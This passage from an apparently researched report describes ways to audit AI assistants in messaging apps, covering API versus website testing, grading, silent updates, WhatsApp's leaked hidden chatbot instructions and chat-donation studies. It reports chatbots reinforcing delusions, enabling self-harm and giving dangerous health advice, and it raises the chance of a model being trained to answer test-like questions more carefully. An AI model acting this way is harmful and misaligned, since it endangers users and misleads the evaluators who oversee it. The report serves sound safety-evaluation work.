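| All protective behaviours | 2.39 | 0.29 | 3.22 | 5.05 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 1.50 |

ChatGPT-4o looked much worse through the API than on the website, and it referred users to help about one-fortieth as often. ChatGPT-5 looked slightly better through the API. Each condition had only 14 conversations, so chance could explain the differences for ChatGPT-5, but it is unlikely to explain the gap in ChatGPT-4o's harmful behaviour.

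Testing through the API also overstated the improvement from one model to the next. ChatGPT-5 reduced harmful behaviour by 85% in the API tests, but by 69% on the website.

A larger study found a smaller gap on more conventional tests. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their websites and APIs. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Adding publicly circulated system prompts and changing the API's settings to imitate the websites did not reliably close the gap. The researchers could not confirm that each website and API ran exactly the same model.

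The gap varies in size and even in direction, so researchers can't test the API and apply a standard correction. Both studies also used websites, and an assistant inside a messaging app may have different instructions from those on a website. A sealed chat also has its own classifiers. The final measurements therefore have to come from the app, in each mode people use, though an API is still useful for trying out questions.

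Wang and colleagues' procedure is a good model. They created new accounts with identical settings, turned off memory, and opened a fresh browser profile for each trial and a fresh chat for each question. They sent each question to the website and the API within seconds of each other so that an update in between could not distort the comparison. They asked each question five times and sent no more than 150 questions in any three hours. At that pace, asking the 300 dosage questions five times would take 30 hours. If a person had to type each question into a phone and save the answer, it would take 50 hours at two minutes per question.

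### Long conversations

One question can show whether the assistant gives a correct dose, but testers need a longer conversation to see how it responds to someone who is losing touch with reality. In Kirgis and colleagues' website conversations, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred users to help about equally often overall. But ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined as the user got worse, while ChatGPT-5's increased until near the end, so a short test would have favoured ChatGPT-4o.

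Long tests need either a script or a simulated user. A fixed script makes conversations comparable, but its next line may not fit what the assistant has just written. A simulated user can respond naturally, but it may also do things that no person would. In one conversation, Kimi K2, playing the user, reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital while continuing to chat. ChatGPT-5 responded encouragingly and did not question the timing. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate their simulated user against real conversations.

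A sensible compromise is to ask most questions once in a new chat and keep long conversations for problems that develop over time, such as flattery, delusions and self-harm. Testers should also ask some factual questions late in a long chat. For example, a user may mention at the start that she takes blood-pressure tablets, then ask about ibuprofen 15 messages later.

### Asking the same question again

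An assistant can answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next without any update, because language models usually generate text partly at random. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions came in families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers counted a family as passed only if the model was right every time across repeated tries and different versions, the average fell to 85.8%.

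These figures do not transfer directly to health advice in a text chat. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. But if an assistant's health advice is also usually right and sometimes wrong, the errors could matter a great deal to someone who asks about a medicine every week.

Asking each question once can give a fair estimate of the share of answers that are wrong, but not of how the errors are distributed across questions. Suppose an assistant wrongly approves 60 of 300 prohibited doses. It might fail on the same 60 questions every time, perhaps because they all concern children's syrup, or it might have a 20% chance of failing on any question. If researchers ask each question five times, they will see at least one failure on 60 questions in the first case and on about 200 in the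 second. The deployer can fix the first problem by correcting what the assistant says about syrup, but the second needs a more general check on dosage answers.

### Grading the answers

Whether experts or a model should grade the answers depends on how clear the grading rule is. A model can do most of the grading for dosage questions, which have agreed answers. Open-ended advice is harder to grade. In the delusion audit, the two human graders agreed well on whether a reply referred the user to help (0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on whether it gave harmful advice (0.13). The harmful-advice figures are therefore among the least reliable in the table above.

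GPT-5 also graded all the replies, and its ratings of their strength matched each human's more closely than the two humans' ratings matched each other. This agreement doesn't prove that GPT-5's ratings were right, and using GPT-5 to grade ChatGPT-5 is a concern. The main findings were the same with either kind of grader, which eases that concern somewhat. But the human graders were undergraduates, and the researchers say more training and less overlap between the categories would have improved agreement.

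For medical advice, clinicians should grade at least the serious cases, without knowing which assistant wrote each answer. They also need a checklist, because an overall mark for quality might conceal incomplete answers. *Large language models for late-life depression* graded crisis responses on whether they were complete and whether the care they recommended was urgent enough. ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in only 12 of 30 cases, and Doubao, a Chinese assistant, in four.

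### Real questions and real histories

As with prohibited doses, a test can show how often the assistant misses an emergency, but not how often users describe one. If ChatGPT Health missed 52% of emergencies in real use, as it did in testing, and 1% of health questions concerned emergencies, about one health question in 200 would get dangerously relaxed advice. If 5% of questions concerned emergencies, about one in 38 would.

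New accounts also lack the history that real users build up. Wang and colleagues turned memory off, and Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats so that one conversation could not influence the next. Both precautions make a test easier to repeat but less like the experience of someone who has confided in the assistant for months. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which ChatGPT and Gemini answered identical prompts differently in real users' sessions than in calls to a model with no stored history. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that memory makes the reinforcement of delusions worse, but could not test this.

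A tester's new Incognito Chat should resemble a real user's quite closely, because each session starts empty. Side Chat is harder to test realistically because it draws on what other people have written in the conversation. Researchers would have to stage whole conversations between several accounts, and they would be guessing at what families and friends write to each other.

### Detection, terms of service and silent updates

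An account that sends 150 neatly written medical questions in an afternoon does not look like an ordinary user's, so the messenger may block it as a bot. A dishonest deployer could also recognise it and give it more careful answers. Wang and colleagues limited their pace partly to avoid bot detection. Researchers can also spread the questions across accounts, and have volunteers ask a few of them from established accounts to see whether the answers differ.

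In sealed chats, if the relay and anonymous credentials work as intended, Meta cannot keep a list of test accounts and route their questions to a better model. It could still train the model, or a classifier inside the enclave, to respond differently to questions that look like a test. Testers can best protect against this by writing questions in the style of real messages.

Terms of service are a more immediate obstacle. eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* describes how Covalen, a Meta contractor, collected rival chatbots' responses to risky prompts written as if by teenagers, although OpenAI bars safety testing it has not requested. An internal document described the work as "comprehensive AI safety benchmarking". The episode shows that companies find this kind of testing useful, even though it may break a rival's rules. A university team without Meta's legal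 resources could lose its accounts halfway through a study. It should read the terms and take legal advice before starting, and save each answer as it arrives.

Updates to an assistant can make even a careful test result obsolete. In August 2025, Spiral-Bench tested ChatGPT-5 through the API and recorded roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. When Kirgis and colleagues used the same 14 openings and the same API name in early October, the ratio had reversed. GPT-5 graded both sets of replies. The human graders' scores for October show a smaller margin, with about 2.6 times as much protective behaviour as harmful, but this is still very different from the August result.

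The model's name did not reflect the change. Researchers can watch for such changes by asking a fixed set of perhaps 50 questions every week, in every mode. They should keep these questions private so that the deployer cannot tune the assistant to them. If the results change sharply, they need to repeat the full test.

### The leaked WhatsApp instructions

A deployer can also change an assistant's answers by giving the model new instructions, without changing the model itself. In October 2026, some of WhatsApp's instructions became public by accident. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) reports that Redact, a company that sells data-deletion software, found that the code of WhatsApp's help pages contained text that never appeared on screen. Redact checked all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 hidden blocks of text on 80 of them.

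Most of the blocks of hidden instructions were routine, and some protected users. One was an instruction never to suggest entering a false age, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages Telling Its AI Chatbot Not to Recommend Privacy Regulators* (2026). But under another, the chatbot was not to recommend contacting a data protection regulator to people who could not delete their account because they had lost their phone or number. Under a third, once a user mentioned a lawyer or a court, the chatbot was not to cite privacy laws, even if the user raised them first.

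WhatsApp told the magazine *WIRED* that the notes were for its support chatbot and that a bug had put them in the pages. It also said it did not want its support chatbots to offer legal advice. That reasonably explains the rule about lawyers, but it explains the rule about regulators less well, since that rule applied to anyone who had lost a phone. WhatsApp itself tells users in its European privacy policy that they can complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission.

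Nobody outside the company knows whether the chatbot followed its instructions because, as The Hacker News points out, Redact read the instructions but not the chatbot's answers. Testers could have gathered the missing evidence with ordinary accounts. A tester with a European number could write that they have lost their phone, want their account deleted and want to know where to complain. They could then ask the same thing from another account and mention a lawyer. If the chatbot never named the regulator in 50 such pairs of conversations, but did name it when asked about other companies, that would be strong evidence of a hidden rule.

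The chance to test the chatbot as it was that month was brief. The notes were still on the pages on 15 October, but WhatsApp had removed them all by the early hours of 18 October. The removal does not show that the chatbot stopped receiving the notes, because WhatsApp described the bug as the notes appearing on the pages.

### Tying a result to a version

Remote attestation could in principle show exactly what a researcher tested in a sealed chat, because the public log of Meta's software also covers prompts and model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. If the researcher saved the fingerprints with each answer, another team could check months later whether the same model and prompts were still in the log.

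Even if every part of such a record worked, its fingerprints would show that a prompt had changed, but not what the prompt contains. If Meta had logged WhatsApp's hidden notes this way, outsiders would have seen only one string of characters replaced by another. The log might have missed the notes altogether, since they were in help pages. A web page that an assistant reads during a chat can affect its answer without changing any fingerprint of the model or its system prompt.

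The log also lists what Meta may run, so if it includes two models, a tester may reach one while most users reach the other. Trail of Bits found in 2025 that log entries did not expire, so a server could have gone back to an old version and still passed the check. The latest edition of Meta's white paper describes a secure clock that lets the enclave enforce expiry dates. Trail of Bits also warned that the check on files Meta does not publish, which include the models and prompts, could fail without anyone noticing.

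Meta has gone further with another product, a model that detects scams on the user's phone. Meta says that it publishes this model's weights and records every version, including experimental ones, in a public log before release. Researchers can therefore test the exact model that users have. Meta might be reluctant to publish the weights of its main assistant because competitors could copy them, but that objection is weaker for publishing the system prompt.

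An ordinary Meta AI chat provides no such proof. The tester can record the date and time, app version, phone, country, language and any model name shown on the screen, and can keep a screen recording of the whole exchange. If Meta later says it has fixed a dangerous answer, the tester can ask the question again but cannot tell whether Meta changed the model, the instructions or a filter.

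## Collecting real conversations from users who agree to share them

Researchers can use ordinary accounts to test how often an assistant approves a dangerous dose, but they need real conversations to measure how often people ask about one. These conversations are stored on users' phones and in their accounts, so researchers have to ask for them. In data donation, users export their own messages or chat logs and consent to share them with researchers. People who studied rumours on WhatsApp first collected messages from groups that anyone could join, then turned to data donation.

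### From public groups to private ones

Anyone with an invitation link can join a public WhatsApp group. Garimella and Tyson (2018), in *WhatsApp, Doc?*, searched the web for such links, found about 2,500 groups and used a script to join 200 chosen at random. From May to October 2017, their phone received 454,000 messages from the 178 groups that were active, which had about 45,800 members. They could read the encrypted messages because a member's phone can decrypt what is sent to the group.

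Garimella and Eckles (2020), in *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups*, collected images from thousands of public groups in the months before India's 2019 election. In the samples they labelled, around 13% of shared images were known misinformation. The peer-reviewed version reports around 10%.

Both figures describe political groups that strangers could join, and choosing groups another way might have given a different rate. For *What Circulates on Partisan WhatsApp in India?*, Chauchard and Garimella instead studied 533 groups run by party workers. The dataset *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* (2026) draws on Brazilian public groups that researchers first found by searching for political keywords, so its messages about vaccines come largely from people who join political groups.

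Family and friends mostly write to each other in private groups. These groups carry the overwhelming majority of WhatsApp messages, according to *Synopsis* (2025), a paper on finding trends in encrypted text. It is still difficult to estimate how much of the content on encrypted platforms is false, according to *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025).

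Researchers who study an AI assistant can't start by joining public groups, because each conversation has one human member and no invitation link. A researcher who opens an account sees only their own chats. The nearest equivalent is a collection such as ShareGPT, made up of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share through a browser extension. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that ShareGPT captures isolated exchanges. People are also more likely to share an answer that is funny or alarming than one that is slightly wrong about a medication.

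### How WhatsApp Explorer works

In *WhatsApp Explorer*, Garimella and Chauchard (2024) describe a tool for collecting messages from private groups. They first tried to recruit donors at random in one district of Uttar Pradesh, in northern India. They planned to contact 800 people but gave up after six days because the share who donated never passed 15%. More than half of the people they reached had no smartphone, had no mobile data or hardly used WhatsApp, so the rate among those who could have donated was at least twice as high.

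The researchers then switched to quotas. Many local fieldworkers each recruited a few people near their homes and had to meet targets for different demographic groups. In pilots, 379 people in Uttar Pradesh donated data from 1,094 chat groups, and 201 people in São Paulo donated data from 792.

A fieldworker visits a potential donor, explains the study and hands over a flyer with the researchers' names, a hotline number and instructions for withdrawing. If the person agrees to donate, they scan a code with their own phone, as they would to use WhatsApp on a computer. The fieldworker never handles the phone or sees any messages, but may glimpse group names.

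The screen then lists every group with at least four members and 15 messages in the past two weeks. All are ticked by default, and the donor can untick any they want to keep private. One-to-one chats never appear, even if the donor wants to share them. The donor can give the past two months of messages, the next two months or both, and the tool disconnects when the time is up. A short survey afterwards covers up to five of the groups, including some the donor held back. The payment, usually phone credit, follows within a few weeks.

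Before storing the text, the tool uses Google software to replace names, phone numbers and email addresses with codes. It also blurs faces and number plates, except in images that appeared in at least five groups and contain nothing personal. People then check the material for identifying details the software missed, such as street signs or tattoos. But as *Synopsis* points out, the rest of each message stays on a central server, so donors still have to trust the researchers.

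Much of this procedure would suit an assistant study, but the ban on one-to-one chats would exclude almost all conversations, leaving only those in which someone questioned Meta AI inside a group. The ban protects the privacy of people who never agreed to take part. That reason is weaker when the other party is a program, although users do tell assistants about other people. In one sample of ChatGPT users, 11% of Nigerian women's health conversations were about someone in their care. Meta's Side Chat draws on what other people have written, so the reason for the ban would apply to it in full.

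Removing names also protects people less when they confide in an assistant. Karnam and colleagues found personal information in 35% of donated ChatGPT conversations and in 51% of those about health. A message that mentions a rare illness, a divorce and a job at the only school in a small town can identify its writer even without a name.

### What 3,500 donors in Uttar Pradesh showed

*Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) analysed a much larger collection from Uttar Pradesh. The survey team picked ten districts at random and ten villages in each. They recruited donors in every village until the mix of ages, castes and religions matched the census, but did not try to match gender. The 3,500 donors shared data from 5,953 groups, with more than 5 million messages from October 2023 to June 2024. The median group had about 100 members.

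WhatsApp labels a message "forwarded many times" once people have passed it on at least five times in a row. A professional fact-checker examined all 2,019 items with this label that appeared between October and December 2023, and classed 401 (20%) as misinformation, 111 as hate speech and 116 as propaganda. The paper counts another 1,149 as harmless and doesn't account for the remaining 242.

The 20% applies only to viral items. Messages with the label made up about 1.4% of the collection, and nobody checked whether the rest were true. If they all were, misinformation would make up about 0.3% of messages. The real share is probably higher, but the study's data are not enough to tell by how much.

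The same caution applies to *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2025), which used the tool in three countries. Misinformation made up over 25% of viral messages from an Indian village, 30% among Indonesian students and 10% in Colombia.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how far harmful messages travelled. They could see when a message first appeared in each donated group, but not which group it came from. They assumed they were observing about 2% of the groups in each chain and used a statistical model to estimate the rest. In this model, each group that received a piece of misinformation passed it on to 3.68 others on average, and the chain continued for 4.86 steps. For harmless viral messages, the figures were 3.47 and 4.77, and for the unchecked messages 2.85 and 4.50.

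Small differences like these compound. If each group passes a message to 3.7 others, the message reaches about 690 groups at the fifth step alone, compared with about 190 if each group passes it to 2.85.

The paper's main estimate is that harmful messages reach about five times as many people as normal ones. But every message labelled harmful had already gone viral, so it is fairer to compare them with harmless viral messages, which reached just over half as many people. This ratio also depends on the model, which overestimated chain length by 17–25% when the researchers tested it on simulated chains about six steps long. The WhatsApp chains seem to be about that short. The finding that harmful messages spread further is more reliable than any exact number, since it held when the researchers assumed they were seeing anywhere from 1% to 5% of the groups.

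WhatsApp limits forwarding because rumours do more harm as they spread, but a wrong answer from an assistant usually has one reader, and the harm grows when many people ask similar questions. Donated group chats could still show how often someone pastes an assistant's answer into a family group and whether anyone there corrects it. Corrections may be rare, since Garimella and colleagues found only a handful of cases in which group members challenged a false viral message.

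### Health conversations from four countries

ChatGPT users can download their whole history, which makes donation much simpler. For a study published in October 2026, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online jobs. A script on each donor's device removed names, email addresses and similar details before the upload. The donors gave 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Of these, 15,555 conversations from 754 people were about health.

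Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded ChatGPT's health answers, with up to five earlier exchanges for context. It rated how likely each answer was to cause harm, how serious the harm could be and how well the answer guarded against it, then gave the answer an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). Each conversation was scored by its worst answer, and a score of 3 or lower counted as high-risk.

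Most conversations scored well, with a median of 6, but about one in five was high-risk. The high-risk share was 8–12% for general health information, 33–40% for questions about symptoms and 40–48% for questions about existing conditions and their care, including medicines.

| | India | Nigeria | Brazil | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | 557 | 243 | 246 | 206 |
| Health conversations | 6,343 | 2,976 | 4,657 | 1,579 |
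| High-risk share of health conversations | 21.5% | 20.6% | 22.3% | 26.3% |
| Users with health conversations who had at least one high-risk | 58.3% | 51.6% | 58.5% | 61.7% |
| Conversations with a known user history: high-risk when graded without it | 29.3% | 38.3% | 26.1% | 36.5% |
| The same conversations: high-risk when graded with it | 44.4% | 51.8% | 42.7% | 51.1% |
| High-risk share with GPT-3.5 | 10.9% | 4.6% | 6.2% | 22.2% |
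| High-risk share with GPT-5.1 | 28.9% | 30.4% | 34.6% | 37.1% |
| High-risk share with GPT-5.2 | 13.8% | 10.0% | 29.7% | 23.7% |

The same answer can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. The researchers could build user profiles for 5,657 conversations from lasting facts, such as illnesses, that the user had mentioned in earlier chats. When Gemini regraded these conversations with the profiles, the share rated high-risk rose by 13–17 percentage points. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe were now rated high-risk.

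For example, ChatGPT suggested lifting heavy weights to a user in India who wanted to tone their muscles. That is reasonable advice for most people, but this user had once mentioned surgery on the small intestine, and heavy lifting could cause a hernia. In every country, risk increased most for questions about fitness.

Part of the rise may come from a change in Gemini's instructions. The second time it graded, it had to look for vulnerabilities and could take off a point for users who had several. The researchers reply that the three separate ratings, whose definitions stayed the same, also moved towards greater risk. That makes it less likely that the new instructions explain the whole rise, but doctors' grades for a sample of these conversations would be better evidence.

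Sealed chats make this problem harder to fix. ChatGPT could in principle have used the earlier conversation about surgery, but an Incognito Chat starts with no history, so the assistant can't warn the woman with the blood-pressure tablets about ibuprofen unless she mentions the tablets or it asks.

### Newer models, types of failure and the grader

The high-risk share rose with each main version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. Smaller models had higher shares, with 30–41% for GPT-5-mini compared with 19–24% for the full GPT-5. GPT-5.2 had a lower share than GPT-5.1, but its results come from only 30 to 282 conversations per country.

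These figures don't prove that each new model gave worse answers, because newer models handled later conversations, when people may have been asking riskier questions. But the pattern remained after adjustment for topic and country. It also appeared among 240 people who took health questions to both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. For them, the high-risk share rose from 19.0% with GPT-5 to 27.8% with GPT-5.1.

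Longer conversations could explain some of the rise, because each conversation gets the score of its worst answer. If every answer has a 2% chance of being high-risk, a conversation with five answers has about a 10% chance of containing one, and a conversation with 15 has about a 26% chance. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella mention longer conversations as a possible cause and claim only that risk did not fall as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT. A rate per answer for each model would help separate the effect of longer conversations from any change in the risk of individual answers.

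One of the researchers read 100 conversations from each country and sorted the 128 high-risk ones by type of failure. A conversation could have more than one type.

| Failure | Conversations out of 128 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect or harmful advice | 61 | Advising against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease |
| No referral, or playing down the urgency | 56 | Listing only harmless causes for chest pain during exertion |
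| Harmful treatment or remedy | 32 | Giving a pregnant user specific doses without telling her to consult anyone |
| Unsafe diagnosis | 32 | Recommending diet and exercise to someone with severe anaemia who needed urgent care |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour or dependence | 32 | Acting as the main support for someone in severe, long-term distress |

Referrals were missing from 61% of high-risk conversations in the Indian sample, compared with 19% in the Nigerian one. Each country had only about 30 such conversations, so the gap is a rough estimate.

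This reading was also the only human check on the safety grades. The researcher found a specific fault in all 128 flagged conversations, which suggests that false alarms were rare, though someone who looks for a fault in an answer that a model has flagged will often find one. The check also gave no estimate of how many dangerous answers Gemini missed. The 82% agreement between a model and a human that the paper reports (0.78 after allowing for chance) is for the program that sorted questions by topic, not the safety grades.

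False alarms distort a rate of 20% much less than a rate of 0.5%, so the broad finding probably holds. A stronger check would have two doctors grade a mix of flagged and unflagged conversations without seeing the scores.

The donors were also unlike the general population. They were active internet users willing to sell their chat history, and at least 70% of those with health conversations in India and Pakistan were men. The paper warns against treating its rates as national figures. It measured risky advice, not injuries.

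Researchers could still use the collection to find the number missing from the dosage specification. They could pick out every question about paracetamol or ibuprofen and count those in which the user proposed a prohibited dose.

### Heavy users, harmed users and teenagers

Karnam and colleagues collected conversations using the right of access in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. This right lets people obtain the personal data a company holds about them. The researchers recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a site that finds paid research participants. Each user needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Donors received $5 for their conversations and up to $7 more for a survey and other files. Half of the donors lived in the United States, so the method isn't confined to Europe.

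The 138,000 conversations cover up to three years, so researchers can follow the same people over time. The share of conversations in which users followed a suggestion from ChatGPT rose from about 11% to almost 50% after the release of GPT-4o, a change that a one-off test could not have found. However, the sample could not have included someone who asks a chatbot only one medical question a year.

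The 19 people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* took part because a chatbot had harmed them or a relative. Some came through a support group, and others through news coverage and word of mouth. The study is useful for its detail about severe cases, but it can't show how common delusions are because the researchers left out logs with no sign of them.

Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 10%. Reporters had also confirmed some of the events that users described, so those chats can be linked to real events, unlike test conversations. Without a comparison group, though, the study can't show which features of the chats led to harm. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest,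 but the same might be true of users who came to no harm.

*YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 344 conversations that 15 people aged 13 to 21 shared from services including ChatGPT, Snapchat's AI and Meta AI. Parents of the younger participants gave consent, and a researcher guided each participant through the export on a video call. The study shows that people can donate ordinary Meta AI chats. The researchers labelled 918 of 3,999 exchanges (23%) unsafe, but participants chose which passages to share, so the rate could be higher or lower in those they withheld.

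| Study | How donors joined | Most useful for | Weakest for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Paid online workers in four countries | Comparing risks across everyday health questions | National rates, older people |
| Karnam and colleagues | Paid participants with long, active histories | Changes in the same person's use over years | Occasional users |
| *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* | Support group, news coverage, word of mouth | How severe cases develop | How common they are |
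| Yu and colleagues | Schools and online notices, with parental consent | Risks that tests designed for adults may miss | Any rate, since donors chose the passages |

A study of an assistant in a messaging app would need at least two of these samples. One should be as broad as possible, to estimate rates of harm. The other should be drawn from people who have come to harm, because a broad sample of a thousand users may not include a single severe case.

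### Who refuses, and what donors delete

Suppose that 15% of the people invited donate their chats, and a fifth of the donated conversations are high-risk. If everyone has the same number of conversations, the donated high-risk conversations make up 3% of the total, and researchers haven't seen the remaining 85%. The true rate could be anywhere from 3%, if none of the unseen conversations are high-risk, to 88%, if all of them are. To narrow that range, researchers have to assume something about the people who refused.

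Refusal follows no single pattern. In the random trial in Uttar Pradesh, the donation rate was almost three times higher in some groups, such as young men. When Garimella and Chauchard asked people in the Brazilian city of Blumenau whether they would donate, young people, men and less affluent people were more willing. In the state of Pernambuco, age, gender, education and income made no significant difference. A correction for refusals developed in one place may therefore be wrong in another.

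The sample that Garimella and colleagues collected in an Indian village was clearly biased. All 31 donors were Hindu men, although Muslims made up a significant part of the population. Some of the viral misinformation there was also hate speech against Muslims, who were missing from the sample.

Weighting can correct for some differences between donors and users overall. Suppose half of an assistant's users are over 35, but only 20% of donors are. Among older users, 30% of conversations are high-risk, compared with 20% among younger users. The unweighted donor average is 22%. If researchers weight the two age groups equally, they get the true figure of 25%.

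Because each older donor now counts four times as much as a younger one, a weighted sample of 1,000 donors is only about as precise as an unweighted sample of 640. Weighting also can't correct for a group that has no donors, such as the Muslims in the village.

Weighting can even make the estimate worse if donors delete their most worrying chats first. Suppose the older donors remove half of their high-risk conversations before exporting. Of every 100 conversations, 85 remain, and 15 of those are high-risk, a rate of 17.6%. The unweighted average is now 19.5%. Weighting lowers it to 18.8%, further from the true 25%, because it gives more influence to the group that deleted the most.

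Deletion does not always hide harm. Someone may delete a chat about an embarrassing rash that the assistant handled well and keep a dangerous answer about painkillers because it seemed ordinary. People who feel that a chatbot harmed them may also be unusually eager to donate, which raises the estimate of harm.

Researchers can look for these biases in several ways:

- Ask everyone, including those who refuse, how often they use the assistant and for what. Answers from people who refuse to donate but agree to a short survey show at least some of the differences.
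- Count what donors withhold. WhatsApp Explorer's survey about excluded groups is a good model, and an assistant study could ask about the general topic of each withheld chat.
- Offer different payments at random. If people who join only for $30 have more high-risk chats than those who join for $5, people who refuse both offers may have more still.
- Compare the donated chats with any totals the deployer publishes, such as the share of conversations about health.

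In the WhatsApp Explorer pilots, donors shared most of the groups they were allowed to share. That is encouraging, but the typical donated group had dozens of members, and people may be much less willing to share their one-on-one conversations with an assistant.

### Chats that leave nothing to donate

All the chatbot studies above relied on saved chat histories, which Incognito Chat doesn't leave. Users can't use a GDPR request to obtain a transcript that Meta never kept, and WhatsApp's reporting function may not cover this mode. Researchers therefore have to recruit people before the conversations happen.

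A diary is the least intrusive option. After each session, participants write down what they asked, what the assistant advised and what they did next. What they did next is missing from most chat logs and is the closest of the three to actual harm. But a diary is poor evidence of whether the advice was correct, because someone who is told the wrong dose of a drug will probably just note that the assistant answered the question. Participants can make the diary more useful by copying their question and the main advice into it before they close the chat.

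Recording conversations preserves their exact wording. WhatsApp Explorer already collects up to two months of future messages with the donor's agreement, then disconnects itself. It works through WhatsApp's web version, so it may not capture a session that exists only on the phone. For those sessions, donors would probably have to take screenshots or record the screen.

People may also behave differently when they know that someone will read their chats. This observer effect is one reason Karnam and colleagues preferred old ChatGPT logs donated by users to WildChat, an archive from a chatbot site whose users knew in advance that it would share their conversations. Even very active WildChat users averaged 2.6 exchanges per conversation, compared with 6 in the donated logs, though other differences between the two services could also explain the gap. The observer effect is likely to be strong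 in Incognito Chat, which people choose because they don't want anyone to read what they write.

Researchers can estimate how much recording discourages use by asking participants to count their Incognito sessions for four weeks and record them in only two of those weeks, chosen at random. If people average ten sessions in an unrecorded week and six in a recorded one, the recordings miss about 40% of their usual sessions. The missing sessions are probably the more private ones.

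Another option is to keep the recordings on participants' phones and let them decide each week which ones to send. Participants can ask the assistant whatever they like and withhold the recording later, and researchers can count how many recordings they withhold. However, the phone would contain the record that Incognito Chat is meant to avoid, so researchers should not ask this of someone whose partner searches their phone.

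Researchers who record current chats may also come across someone in immediate danger. Garimella and Chauchard promise to consult an ethics board within three days if they find evidence of serious harm. Three days is too long for someone who has just told an assistant about an overdose. A study should either check recordings quickly enough to respond, or tell participants that nobody is watching and give them a number to call.

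Researchers can sometimes avoid recording private chats. They can take real questions from ordinary chats that users have donated, remove personal details, and enter the questions in Incognito Chat from their own accounts. This works best for opening questions. Later messages are harder to reuse because they respond to answers that Incognito Chat may not give.

The method also assumes that people ask similar questions in sealed and ordinary chats. Researchers could test this by asking participants to keep a diary that records only the topic of each session. If 30% of sealed chats but 10% of donated ordinary chats concerned mental health, the researchers could triple the share of mental-health questions in their test. They would still not know whether people describe those problems more frankly when they believe nobody else can read the chat.

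## Running tiplines and user reporting

Fact-checking organisations on WhatsApp run tiplines, which are accounts where users can forward messages they find suspicious without sharing the rest of their chats. A deployer can collect similar reports about its assistant through a button under each answer. Both methods depend on users noticing that something may be wrong.

### From forwarded message to reply

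Suppose a man in Delhi receives a message about alkaline foods and COVID-19 and forwards it to a tipline's number. The fact-checkers can read it because he chose to send it. Software searches for an existing check of the claim and, if it finds one, replies at once. Otherwise, a fact-checker looks for reliable sources and writes a verdict, which the man receives later. *Lead Stories Launches Fact Checking Tipline on WhatsApp* (Schenk, 2024) describes this combination of automatic search and human reporters at an American fact-checking site.

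The software also groups near-duplicates so that nobody has to check the same rumour hundreds of times. It reduces each image to a short code that changes only slightly when someone crops or compresses it, then groups images with similar codes. For text, a language model turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a new message's numbers are close enough to those of an earlier message, the software puts the two in the same group, even if they are in different languages.

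During India's 2019 election, one tipline received a false message telling people to demand a "challenge vote" if their names were missing from the voter list. It arrived 2,121 times, in 213 versions and five languages.

### The 2019 Indian election

That tipline was Checkpoint, which the Indian organisation PROTO ran with software from the non-profit Meedan. *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) compared its messages with those from more than 5,000 public political groups that researchers were monitoring at the time. From March to June 2019, the tipline received 157,995 messages, of which 82,676 were unique.

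The tipline caught much of the most popular material. Of the images shared more than 100 times in the public groups, 67% also reached the tipline. For texts, the figure was 23%, whereas published Indian fact-checks and the tweets they linked to matched only 10% of the popular texts.

The tipline also often received images before they appeared in the monitored groups. This was true of about half of all images and about 80% of the most-shared tenth. The researchers suggest that these images had already been passing through private chats and smaller groups.

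Only about a quarter of the tipline's image clusters (5,811 of 23,597) matched anything in the public groups. The rest may include rumours from private chats, which researchers could not see without the tipline. But nobody checked how many of the images made a factual claim, so the rest may also include holiday photos and advertisements.

An Indian journalist checked the 559 text clusters with at least five different versions and found that 257 (46%) contained a claim that someone could fact-check. Many of the others were spam or messages to the tipline itself, such as reminders from people still waiting for a reply. Of the clusters with claims, 93% matched something in the public groups, but claims with five or more versions were already fairly popular.

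Kazemi and colleagues also estimated how much sharing a tipline could prevent. For images that appeared in both the tipline and the public groups, 38.9% of shares in the groups came after someone first submitted the image to the tipline. For texts, the figure was 32%. These are upper limits, reached only if a fact-checker gave a verdict immediately and everyone who saw it stopped sharing.

Checkpoint could not have come close to that limit. When it launched, Poynter, an American journalism institute, reported that the project was mainly for research and did not promise everyone an answer, but many users wanted one. Kazemi and colleagues knew of no successful tipline that existed only for research, so they advise academics to work with fact-checkers who can reply.

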